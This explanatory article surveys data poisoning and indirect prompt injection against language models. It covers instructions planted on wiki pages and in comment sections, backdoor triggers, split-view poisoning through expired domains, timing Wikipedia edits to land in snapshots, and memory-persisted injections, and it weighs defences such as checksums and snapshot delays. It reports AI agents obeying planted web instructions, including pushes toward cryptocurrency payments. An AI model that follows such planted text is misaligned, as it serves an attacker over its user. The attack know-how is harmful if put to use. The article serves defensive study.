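# Dormant Instructions Planted in Public Datasets and Wiki Pages

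## How text on a public page can steer an AI

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, most of it from the public web, and many products built on such models also fetch web pages while they answer a question. Anyone can add text to some of those pages by editing a wiki, commenting on an article or posting in a forum, and people can also publish pages of their own. A stranger with no access to an AI company can therefore place text in the data its models learn from or in the pages they are given when answering a question.

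*Data poisoning* means placing text or images where an AI will learn from them, in order to change its behaviour. *Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in material that an AI reads while doing a task for someone else. Either can produce a *dormant instruction*, which is planted text, or a behaviour learned from it, that has no visible effect until a particular input or reader triggers it.

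### What a model learns from

Models process text as *tokens*, which are often whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. Developers also measure their data in tokens. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Whatever the model retains of a document after training is spread across the weights, so nobody can simply look it up and delete it.

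*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the usual order of training as *pretraining* on a massive and varied corpus (the body of training text), followed by *post-training* on a target dataset that is often orders of magnitude smaller. Many developers now add a "midtraining" stage between the two, with more specialised material. Pretraining gives the model its language and most of its knowledge, and post-training turns it into an assistant or agent through example conversations and rewards for good answers.

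Most companies keep their training data private, so the best view of how much each source contributes comes from Olmo 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released with all of its data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and only 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. The 0.04% understates Wikipedia's role, because question-and-answer sets made from its text supplied 3% of the 100 billion tokens used in the later midtraining stage. Similar sets made from Reddit, the discussion site, supplied another 5.9%. Developers can therefore rework text that members of the public wrote and use it again at a later stage, where it makes up a larger share of the data.

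Most crawled text never reaches a model's training data. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed spam, very short or repetitive pages, and non-English text, then duplicates, leaving 9.7 billion. About 3.2 billion went into the final mix. None of the steps that Ettinger and colleagues list is meant to find sentences addressed to an AI.

Commercial developers describe a similar process in less detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text generated by other models) as training data. The company's crawler, the program that collects web pages, skips pages that require a password or sign-in, and the company then removes duplicates and filters the rest. Anthropic's (2026) summary of the training data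 for another model, Claude Opus 5, gives a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026 and says the crawlers may meet "most forms of publicly available online data". That data could include a wiki edit from any month of that period.

### What a deployed system reads

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its *context*, the text it receives as input when it produces an answer, changes from one request to the next. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the system's tools have fetched. In a product with web search, the model writes a query, and ordinary software runs the search, downloads some of the results and adds their text to the context. The model then generates its answer from all of this text together.

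Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining prompt injection* that the model receives all its text together as one sequence of tokens, with nothing in it to mark which parts are the developer's instructions and which are only material to read. Developers do label fetched text, but the labels help only as far as training has taught the model to respect them.

An *agent* is a system that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools that let it send email, edit files or buy things. Some agents also have a *memory*, a store of notes saved from one session and loaded into the context of later ones.

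### One sentence, three routes

Suppose someone edits a wiki article about lighthouses to include a sentence asking any AI that reads the page to answer in rhyme. Human visitors would take the sentence for a joke or skip it.

A model might learn from a sentence planted on a wiki page if the page ends up in its training data. For that to happen, someone has to take a *snapshot* of the wiki (a copy fixed at one moment) while the sentence is there, and a developer has to choose that copy, keep the article through filtering and train on it. Later, a user has to supply an input that brings out the learned behaviour. The person who planted the sentence controls none of these steps, so Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) call such an attacker's influence "indirect and probabilistic" in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. "Dormant" here describes both the years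 in which the sentence is one line in a corpus and the time after training in which the model has learned a behaviour that nobody has yet set off. Researchers call such a behaviour a *backdoor*, and the word, string or situation that sets it off a *trigger*.

A single sentence planted in training data would almost certainly fail. Training teaches a model to continue text, not to obey it, and one request among trillions of tokens has little effect. The experiments that succeeded used many documents, although Souly, Rando and colleagues needed only 250 to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, or weights (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). A behaviour that the model does learn can last as long as anyone runs the model, though Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

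The delays can be long. The Olmo team used a Wikipedia copy with a cutoff of March 2023 for a model they described in December 2025. If that copy had contained the lighthouse sentence, deleting it from the page in April 2023 would not have removed it from the training data.

A page can steer an AI faster, and with less text, when the AI reads it live than when it trains on it. The instruction lies dormant until a system fetches the page. For example, if an article about lighthouses contains an instruction to answer in verse, an AI that finds the article while answering a user's question may reply in verse. One sentence can be enough, because it is in the model's context. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that instructions on a web page affected the replies of the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser, which could read whatever page the user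 had open. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that attackers now try this on live websites, in one case to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The effect normally ends with the conversation, but it can recur whenever another user's AI reads the page, until someone removes the instruction.

An agent with a memory can turn that passing effect into a lasting one. Suppose it reads the article while planning a holiday and saves the request for rhyme in its notes. The note has no effect until the next week, when the user asks about a tax form, the software loads the note, and the reply rhymes. Nothing in that second session points to a wiki, and the user may never have seen the article. The note lasts until someone deletes it or the software discards it. Greshake and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, when add-ons for ChatGPT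 could already save conversations along with the documents retrieved in them. They also pointed out that several applications might share one memory, so a model in one could write a note that affects another.

The same protective measure can work well on one route and do nothing on another, as the lighthouse sentence shows:

| Measure | Learned into the weights | Read from the live page | Saved to memory |
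|---|---|---|---|
| An editor deletes the sentence | Helps only before the snapshot | Stops it, once search tools drop their old copies | Helps only before the agent reads the page |
| The developer filters the corpus | May remove the sentence | No effect | No effect |
| Post-training | May weaken the habit | May teach the model to ignore requests in web pages | The same, if the model can still tell that the note came from a page |
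| The system labels fetched text as untrusted | No effect on what the model has learned | Makes compliance less likely | Helps only if the label stays with the note |
| The user inspects and clears the memory | No effect | No effect | Stops it, unless the agent reads the page again |
| The developer retrains on a clean corpus | Removes the habit | No effect on the page | No effect on the note |

Only a very early deletion covers all three columns, and a volunteer would have to notice one odd sentence before any crawler or agent accesses the page.

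### Instructions, false claims and text meant to degrade

The request for rhyme is an *instruction*, so it works on a model reading the page live only if the model treats it as something to follow. A *false claim* can affect a model's answers even if the model ignores every instruction on the page. If the same person had written that a white lighthouse is green, a model that had learned or fetched the claim could repeat it to anyone who asked about the building's colour, so an ordinary question would replace the trigger. Teaching models to ignore commands in web pages does little against this because the page contains no command. A defender has to compare sources instead.

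Other text, such as nonsense or faulty computer code, is meant to *degrade* a model's output, either in general or only under some condition. With one backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, the model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, calls this a "denial-of-service" attack because someone could use it to make a model useless on chosen material.

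Graf and colleagues classify attackers by aim rather than by the content they plant. Some attackers want to reach the model's users with particular claims or recommendations. Others want to harm the model itself, which Graf and colleagues define to include getting it to produce harmful outputs. The two classifications only partly overlap, because a planted instruction can serve either aim. Content matters more to a defender because cleaning steps act on content. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted material. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and from text that repeated an instruction, but about two-thirds of the false claims came through with their meaning largely intact. This is expected, since the rewriting is meant to change the words and keep the meaning.

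Researchers have traced text meant to degrade AI models from public web servers into a training dataset. Some opponents of AI run "tarpits", which hold a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, or services that feed it plausible but wrong text and code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, followed the output of three such tools. They found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. These numbers are tiny beside billions of documents, and a page's presence in a dataset does not show that it changed a model. The tarpit page was probably meant mainly to waste a crawler's time. Still, the findings show that text on a public page can reach a pretraining dataset outside the laboratory without anyone breaking into a system.

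### Early research

Most early studies of data poisoning, which predate chatbots, looked at attacks that made a model worse overall, often by corrupting a large share of its training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) instead added around 50 altered images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000. The resulting model recognised ordinary faces as well as before, but when a chosen visual pattern was present, such as a particular pair of reading glasses, it identified the wearer as a person of the attacker's choice more than 90% of the time. Routine testing therefore gave no reason for suspicion, and backdoors in text are hard to detect for the same reason.

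In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) extended concealed data poisoning to language models. One target was a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. With 50 planted examples, they made it more likely to label a negative review positive if the review contained a chosen phrase. None of the examples contained the phrase, so searching the training data for it would not find them. The concealed attack was less reliable, working 49% of the time for one film title, against 100% when the examples mentioned the title. Accuracy on other reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The effect was weaker on a model that writes text, where 150 concealed examples made nearly a fifth of its output about one product negative. These attacks used single-task datasets much smaller than a web-scale corpus.

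People already knew that a user could get a model to ignore its instructions. In 2023, after companies had connected chatbots to search engines, Greshake and colleagues asked what happens when the user is innocent and the malicious instructions come from a page the system has retrieved. They named this problem indirect prompt injection.

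## Securing wiki snapshots and dataset downloads

Chen, Wallace and their colleagues put the altered examples into the training data themselves, which left open whether an outsider could get them into a dataset that someone else builds from the web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an outsider could do so with two common kinds of dataset. One is a list of web addresses, where the content at an address can change after the dataset's maker has looked at it. The other is a snapshot of a site such as Wikipedia, which can preserve a bad edit that editors remove minutes later. Both weaknesses have fairly simple repairs. Some dataset maintainers have adopted the one for address lists, but there is no public record that Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has adopted the one for snapshots.

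### When the content behind a list changes

LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, consists of about five billion web addresses, each with a caption. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies can raise copyright and privacy problems, so dataset makers often publish only the list. Users then download the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years later.

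The dataset's list of web addresses stays the same while the websites change. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack *split-view poisoning*, because the dataset's maker and its later user see different things at the same address. They concentrated on expired domains. If a website's owner stops paying to renew its domain name, someone else can register the name and decide what appears at every old address under it. The new owner cannot change the captions or add addresses to the list, but does not need to know when the next download will happen.

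To measure the exposure, the team looked up every domain in ten image datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They treated a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and then checked whether a registrar was offering it for sale. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but new ones could be exposed too. When COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, an attacker could already have taken over 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the first domains had expired in that time.

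This matters only if people still download the images instead of reusing old copies. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images. Their server answered every request with "not found", so people downloading a dataset got no images from those domains, just as they would have if the domains had stayed expired.

The server logged about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary crawlers. The team counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the purchased domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests. For Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, this rule cut the number of visiting addresses from 2,401 a month to 64. It probably missed people who spread a download over several machines. Even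 so, the team counted more than 800 downloads in six months that a hostile domain owner could have poisoned. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, the slides for a talk on the study, Carlini told anyone who had downloaded one of these datasets in that time that they had trusted him not to poison them.

The team also tested what an attacker could do with control of 0.01% of a dataset or less. They swapped some of the pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, left the captions alone, and used the result to train a model that matches images with text. Each attack used 1,000 swapped images, or about 0.00025% of the dataset. Ten attacks tried to make the model give a particular picture a wrong label, and six succeeded. Another ten tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as explicit, and nine succeeded. These success rates are rough because they come from only ten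 targets of each kind and a single training run, but they show that an attacker would not need the whole 0.01% or any control over the captions.

### Checksums and their cost

The fix is a *checksum*, a short string that a program computes from a file. With a cryptographic method such as SHA-256, changing even one pixel of an image changes the checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same checksum. The dataset's maker publishes a checksum beside each address. The downloading program recomputes it from whatever the website returns and discards any file that doesn't match.

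Checksums stop split-view poisoning, provided that the dataset's maker computed them from the original files and the user's software checks them. They also cause many harmless images to be rejected, because website owners resize, crop and re-encode their pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. A strict check would therefore have rejected 1.8 million images, about 62% of those still available, and left a third of the original dataset.

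A *perceptual hash* summarises how a picture looks, so a resized copy usually still matches. COYO-700M came with these hashes. Perceptual hashes help to find accidental changes but offer little protection against an attacker, who can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's.

The maintainers of six datasets published SHA-256 checksums of the image contents after the team contacted them. The table shows the status of eight of the datasets when the final version of the paper appeared at a security conference in 2024.

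| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Checksums of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | Yes, since version 1.2 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | Yes |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | No |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | Perceptual hashes only |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | Added after the warning |
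| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | No |

Even where the last column has a "yes", downloaders may not check the files. PubFig and FaceScrub had checksums before the study began, but no official download program. For each dataset, Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial scripts and found only one that could verify the files. For the larger datasets, they added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests their server received. Checking is still optional there, and the LAION-400M maintainers also made their checksums optional. The team attributes this to many people preferring a more accurate model to a more secure one. Someone judging a model trained on such a dataset should therefore ask whether the developer turned checking on and how many files the check rejected.

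The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no flaw in any established defence. The team agreed that the attack works only without such protection, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked it, as had three more released after the team first published its findings. The reviewers have a point about scientific novelty, but because integrity protection helps only those who use it, the reply is more useful to defenders.

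### Image datasets since 2023

LAION withdrew its original lists from public access for a reason unrelated to poisoning. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) attributes the withdrawal to child sexual abuse material. A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, followed in 2024. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION removed 2,236 links by comparing addresses and image hashes with lists of known illegal content. This method finds pictures that someone has already reported, so it would not detect a new picture at an old address.

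Some newer datasets avoid the problem by including the images themselves. *MONET* (2026) describes a collection of 103.8 million image-text pairs, 46.3 million of them from LAION-2B-en and 18.5 million from COYO, that its makers distribute as complete files. Everyone who downloads MONET gets the same images, even if the source websites have since changed. But if an image was changed before MONET's makers obtained it, every copy of the dataset contains the changed version.

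Developers also still download files from lists of web addresses. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that an April 2026 crawl of addresses from DataComp, another large image dataset, retrieved about 283 million files, or 76.1% of those it tried. Most of the failed addresses are ordinary dead links, but some of their domains may be for sale.

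### When a snapshot keeps a bad edit

An attacker cannot keep control of a Wikipedia page because editors undo most vandalism quickly, often within minutes. But Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy the live site, so developers train on the snapshots that Wikimedia publishes. If a bad edit is live when the page is copied, it stays in that snapshot even after editors undo it.

An attacker who edits a wiki page at a random time would usually miss the moment when the snapshot copies it. Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot schedule was predictable, so an attacker can make an edit just before the page is copied. They call this *frontrunning poisoning*.

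They tested the idea without editing any articles. They used 18 months of Wikipedia's complete public edit history, from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reverts from the wording of editors' comments, assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two. About 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit. They combined these times with the uncertainty in the snapshot schedule and estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in one snapshot.

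The figure means that if someone had made one well-timed bad edit to every article, about 6.5% of those edits would have ended up in the snapshot. It does not refer to a particular set of vulnerable articles. Nobody could edit every article this way in practice, because Wikipedia blocks vandals' internet addresses and limits how quickly people can edit. The calculation ignores both defenses and uses some hindsight about the best timing, which raises the estimate. Other assumptions lower it, since the team allowed only one attempt per article and counted every uncertainty about the schedule against the attacker. The 6.5% is therefore more useful as a rough chance of success for one edit than as a forecast of how much of Wikipedia anyone could corrupt.

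Estimates tended to be higher for smaller language editions. The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of the 35, the estimate was higher than for English, mainly because the snapshots were more predictable. These numbers are less certain because they depend on recognising the words for "revert" in each language, and none of the researchers was an active Wikipedia editor. The warning about blocks and rate limits also applies.

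How much a poisoned snapshot matters depends on how heavily a developer relies on it. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, but Graf and colleagues put its share of a modern pretraining corpus at 0.067% of documents. On that basis, 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the corpus, which is still far more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely on Wikipedia more than developers of English ones, and several of the smaller editions had the highest estimates.

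### Delaying or shuffling the snapshot

Both defences that Carlini and colleagues propose give editors more time to make corrections. In the first, Wikimedia would copy an article, hold the copy for a fixed period, and then publish it with any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. The corrections have to come from trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

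On English Wikipedia, editors had reverted about 50% of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day. Holding the snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would cut the share of bad edits that survive from about 50% to 10%. Training a large model takes far longer than a day, so the delay would barely slow developers down.

Those percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so both leave out bad edits that nobody has noticed. Waiting longer does not help against such an edit until somebody notices it, which is the defence's main limit against dormant instructions. The team itself warns of changes that look valid to a human reviewer and affect only what a machine learns.

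In 2026, Wikimedia's engineers made their own count of revert times and recorded it in *Spike*, a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. Across all Wikimedia's wikis and their full history, 55% of reverted edits were undone within 48 hours. With a more reliable marker, available for recent years, the figure was 70%, or 78% for Wikipedias alone. These figures are well below 90% in a day, but they cover every language and every kind of revert. One participant pointed out that a revert long after the edit usually reflects a change in the site's conventions rather than a bad edit. The count therefore doesn't refute the 90% figure, but it suggests that a developer who can wait a week should wait longer than a day.

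The second defence is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody can predict when a particular article will be copied. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the snapshot takes 24 hours, an average bad edit is live for 2.5/24 of that time, so roughly 89.5% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) are protected.

The unprotected 10% cannot be compared with the smaller 6.5% that an attacker could supposedly reach without the defence, because the 6.5% comes from a calculation that assumed the worst for the attacker wherever there was doubt, while the 10% is a simple average. The study does not calculate both cases the same way, so it gives no figure for how much random ordering would reduce the risk. Individual edits also varied widely around the average. Half of the reverted edits lasted less than five minutes, and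 a minority lasted much longer than 2.5 hours. The 10% figure is also based on the assumption that an attacker does not use other accounts to restore an edit after editors remove it.

The delay looks stronger than random ordering because it lets the snapshot benefit from corrections that editors would make anyway, while random ordering makes an attacker rely on luck. Carlini and colleagues also describe the delay as the more comprehensive option.

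### What Wikimedia has changed

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its snapshot system, but there is no public record that it adopted random ordering or a holding period to defend against planted edits.

Wikimedia's published reasons for rebuilding its dump system concern reliability. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) states the aim as being able to guarantee a level of service. The new system builds its files from a table of every revision of every page, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* calls for daily and monthly comparisons with the wikis' own databases to find anything missing or wrong. These checks make the copy more faithful, but a faithful copy also includes any planted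 sentence that an article contained at the time.

According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), Wikimedia published the new files in January 2026 and cut its snapshots from two a month to one. That gives an attacker about half as many chances a year, but a bad edit that gets into a snapshot now stays in the latest copy for about twice as long. On its *Wikimedia Downloads* page, the Wikimedia Foundation tells users to move from the old XML files to the new ones, but Wikimedia kept one widely useful old file, which holds the current text of articles without their history.

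The new files also come with SHA-256 checksums, which Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes as a replacement for two older methods. The checksums let a developer confirm that a download is complete and that nobody altered it in transit, but they don't show whether the articles were sound when Wikimedia copied them. The checksum file itself is also worth checking. In September 2025, a user reported on Wikimedia Phabricator (2025) that one checksum file for English Wikipedia had shrunk to 476 bytes, from 124 kilobytes a month earlier.

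Developers can do some of the repair themselves if they use the files that contain each page's full history. For example, the software for *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset for studying how French Wikipedia regulates itself, treats a revision as a revert if its text is identical to one of the previous 15 versions. It leaves both the revert and the edits it undid out of the text tables, so vandalism that was reverted this way doesn't appear there.

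This works only if the revert happened before the history file ends, which a frontrunning attacker tries to prevent. But a developer could take each article as it stood a week before the end of the file and use the last week of history only to find reverts. That would create the holding period that Carlini and colleagues recommended, without Wikimedia having to do anything. The old file of current text does not allow this because it has no history.

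Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, may also help. In April 2026 it began including revert-risk scores in its data from Wikidata, a sister project that stores facts in structured form. The scores estimate how likely an edit is to be reverted, so a developer could set aside high-scoring entries until someone has reviewed them. Wikimedia Enterprise also publishes a dataset of English and French Wikipedia articles for machine learning, which it updated in May 2026. That dataset is a snapshot too, so its users also need to check when the copy was made and whether it includes later corrections.

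Checksums and holding periods are much harder to apply to the ordinary web pages that make up most of a pretraining corpus. Carlini and colleagues point out that the web has no trusted original to compare a page with, and no community of editors watches over all of it. They suggest accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many separate sites, which would force an attacker to control many of them, but they did not test this. They also propose public logs that would show whether everyone received the same version of a dataset. Such a log could expose a substituted file, but not a comment planted on a website before the crawler first arrived.

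## Measuring and reducing what survives crawling and filtering

A comment planted on an ordinary website can reach a language model only if it survives the *curation pipeline*, the series of programs a developer uses to turn crawled pages into training text. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment planted on a random page from a recent crawl would have about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the corpus. That chance is small for any one page, but a crawl can cover billions of pages. Most comments that don't survive are excluded because of the page they are on, not because a filter recognises them.

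### From crawl to corpus

Developers who build on Common Crawl choose different filters, but *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing web data, describes the core design of their pipelines as "largely homogeneous". Olmo 3 is a good example because Ettinger and colleagues published how much text the main steps of its pipeline removed.

A crawler saves each page's HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025) reports 2.16 billion pages from 46 million hosts in Common Crawl's archive for that month. The Olmo team combined 104 such archives. Crawling is meant to cover as much of the web as site owners allow, so nothing at this step examines a page's content.

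An extraction program then pulls the readable text out of the HTML and discards menus, footers and hidden elements. The Olmo team used Resiliparse, and the FineWeb team used Trafilatura. Both programs apply hand-written rules, mostly about page structure. Reader comments are ordinary visible text, so they often stay in.

Next, rule-based filters drop pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or common spam phrases. A language filter removes non-English pages. Together these steps removed 84.6% of the Olmo team's web documents, leaving 38.8 billion.

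Deduplication saves computing time, since training on the same text repeatedly teaches a model little. Exact copies made up 67% of what was left, and near-copies made up 23% of the remainder. The team then deleted long passages that recurred across documents. In another collection, *CuraWeb* (2026), removing exact copies cut the number of documents from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion.

When the Olmo team found several near-copies of a page, they kept the one crawled most recently. This discards a planted comment if a moderator deleted it before the last crawl, but it replaces a clean version with a planted one if someone added the comment shortly before that crawl.

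Finally, a small model called a *quality classifier* scores each document by how closely it resembles examples of good text. Ettinger and colleagues used chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as good examples, and ordinary web text as bad ones. They dropped low-scoring documents and repeated high-scoring ones. In one illustration of the method, the top 5% appear seven times, so a document that gets into the corpus may appear more than once.

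Developers built all these steps to save computing time or raise a model's test scores. The filters target spam, gibberish and duplicates, so a false claim in fluent English does not trigger them. Most steps also keep or drop whole pages, and a comment of a few dozen words barely changes a long article's score.

Zhang and colleagues took poisoned data from three published attacks and ran each poisoned set and its clean counterpart through the same filters. The survival rates within each pair never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. They also tested code from a service that feeds crawlers deliberate errors. A public code-cleaning pipeline kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered GitHub code, even though about two-thirds of the service's code files that the team checked by hand were faulty.

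### The chance that a planted comment gets in

Graf and colleagues call their analysis HalfLife. It estimates the *inclusion probability*, the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in the final training corpus, by multiplying three numbers:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The researchers got the first number by searching 181,857 pages from the December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment system, which they found on 3.4%. For the other two, they replaced the comments in stored copies of pages with short questions and answers of their own, then ran the pages through Resiliparse and the Olmo team's filters. They posted nothing on real websites. The 5.5% for filtering is the product of three survival rates. The table follows 100,000 crawled pages through the whole process.

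| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 2,445 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | about 704 |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | about 284 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | about 134 |

Graf and colleagues also deduplicated whole documents, which made no difference. The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a gap the team did not consider significant. The filters were therefore mostly removing pages they would have removed without the planted comments, for example because the page was in another language. The loss of 94.5% of pages in filtering is not evidence that the filters detect planted text.

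Every page without comments also counts as a failure in the 0.13% figure. Among pages with comments, the planted text survived about 4% of the time (0.719 × 0.055).

To show that 0.13% is a lot, Graf and colleagues compare it with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 data pool. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. Measuring both as shares of the filtered documents would make the figure for comments larger, because filtering shrinks the total. But the comparison assumes a planted comment on every page that accepts comments, which nobody could achieve. It shows that comment sections offer more room to plant text than Wikipedia does, but it doesn't predict how much of a corpus anyone would poison.

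Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for a simple backdoor. Graf and colleagues estimate that getting that many into a corpus would take attempts on between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider within reach of automated posting. Planted text that enters the corpus may still not have the intended effect. In the team's own training runs, later training weakened its effect, especially in the larger models.

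### How far to trust the estimate

The study's introduction gives the inclusion probability as 0.15%, not 0.13%, and does not explain the difference. A second count in its appendix may be the reason. In 100 of the crawl's archive files, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with a comment system, of which 84,429 accepted posts from people without an account. Vaughan and Nagel's totals imply about 21,600 pages per file, so about 17% of pages would have comment systems and about 3.9% would have open ones. Using 3.9% in the formula instead of 3.4% gives 0.15%. The 17% is harder to reconcile with the 3.4%, though it may include pages whose software supports comments but that have none. The share of pages that take comments could be off by a factor of several, which matters much more than the gap between 0.13% and 0.15%.

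The simulation also assumes that a site accepts the planted comment and that nobody removes it before the crawler arrives. Real sites have spam filters and moderators, which would lower the figure. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect protections that run on a site's own server.

Another developer's pipeline could give a very different result. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same pages through three extraction programs and then applied identical filters. Only 39% of the surviving pages survived with more than one program. Combining the results of all three gave up to 71% more training text, which appeals to developers running short of data. It also means that a planted comment can enter the training text if it survives extraction and filtering with any one of the three programs.

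Zhang and colleagues found similar variation with the error-feeding service. Reproductions of three public pipelines kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of its prose. They kept 0.2%, 8.7% and 15.3% of unfiltered web pages, partly because most of those pages were not in English.

The language filter also matters in HalfLife, where it removed about 60% of the pages that reached it. A developer building a multilingual corpus would keep more of those pages, so the 0.13% figure may be too low in that case. Graf and colleagues also warn that languages with little text online may be easier to poison.

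Commercial developers also run their own crawlers, which may visit different pages, return more often or filter differently. Common Crawl is a reasonable stand-in because many public datasets use it, but nobody outside a company can check how well the estimate fits that company's data.

One small piece of evidence suggests that simulated filtering predicts real results. When Zhang and colleagues ran archived pages from a crawler tarpit through their copy of the FineWeb pipeline, 3.0% survived. They then searched the part of the published FineWeb dataset that came from two crawls, which had captured 36 of the tarpit's pages. At a 3.0% survival rate, they would expect to find about one page, and they found one. A single page can't confirm the rate, since finding none would also have been unsurprising, but finding ten would have cast doubt on the method.

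### Advertisements and rewritten text

HalfLife can also show that a route into training data does not work. Advertising networks let outsiders put content on millions of pages, so Graf and colleagues checked whether advertisements reach training text. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the browser fetches the advertisement only when someone opens the page, and Common Crawl stores the page without it.

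Some crawlers do load pages as a browser would, so the team tried that on 10,000 pages. Most of the advertisements then appeared in separate frames, whose contents browsers keep apart from the rest of the page. About 5.6% of the slots had text in the page itself, but the team inspected it and found only automatic link suggestions and stray code, none of it from an advertiser. Advertisements of this kind therefore have almost no chance of surviving extraction. The test excluded sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner places directly.

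Rewriting pages with a language model gives more mixed results. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had already passed the filters, then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase the pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages tested | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish following a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| A repeated instruction following a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
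| A harmful answer following a trigger | 300 | The trigger in 6.7%, the answer's content in 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing left most of the harmful content in the corpus but usually removed the trigger, which should prevent the model from learning to connect the trigger with harmful answers. Rewriting is therefore a fair defence against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters. The exact rates come from one model and one set of instructions, and in most of the tests another model judged what had survived.

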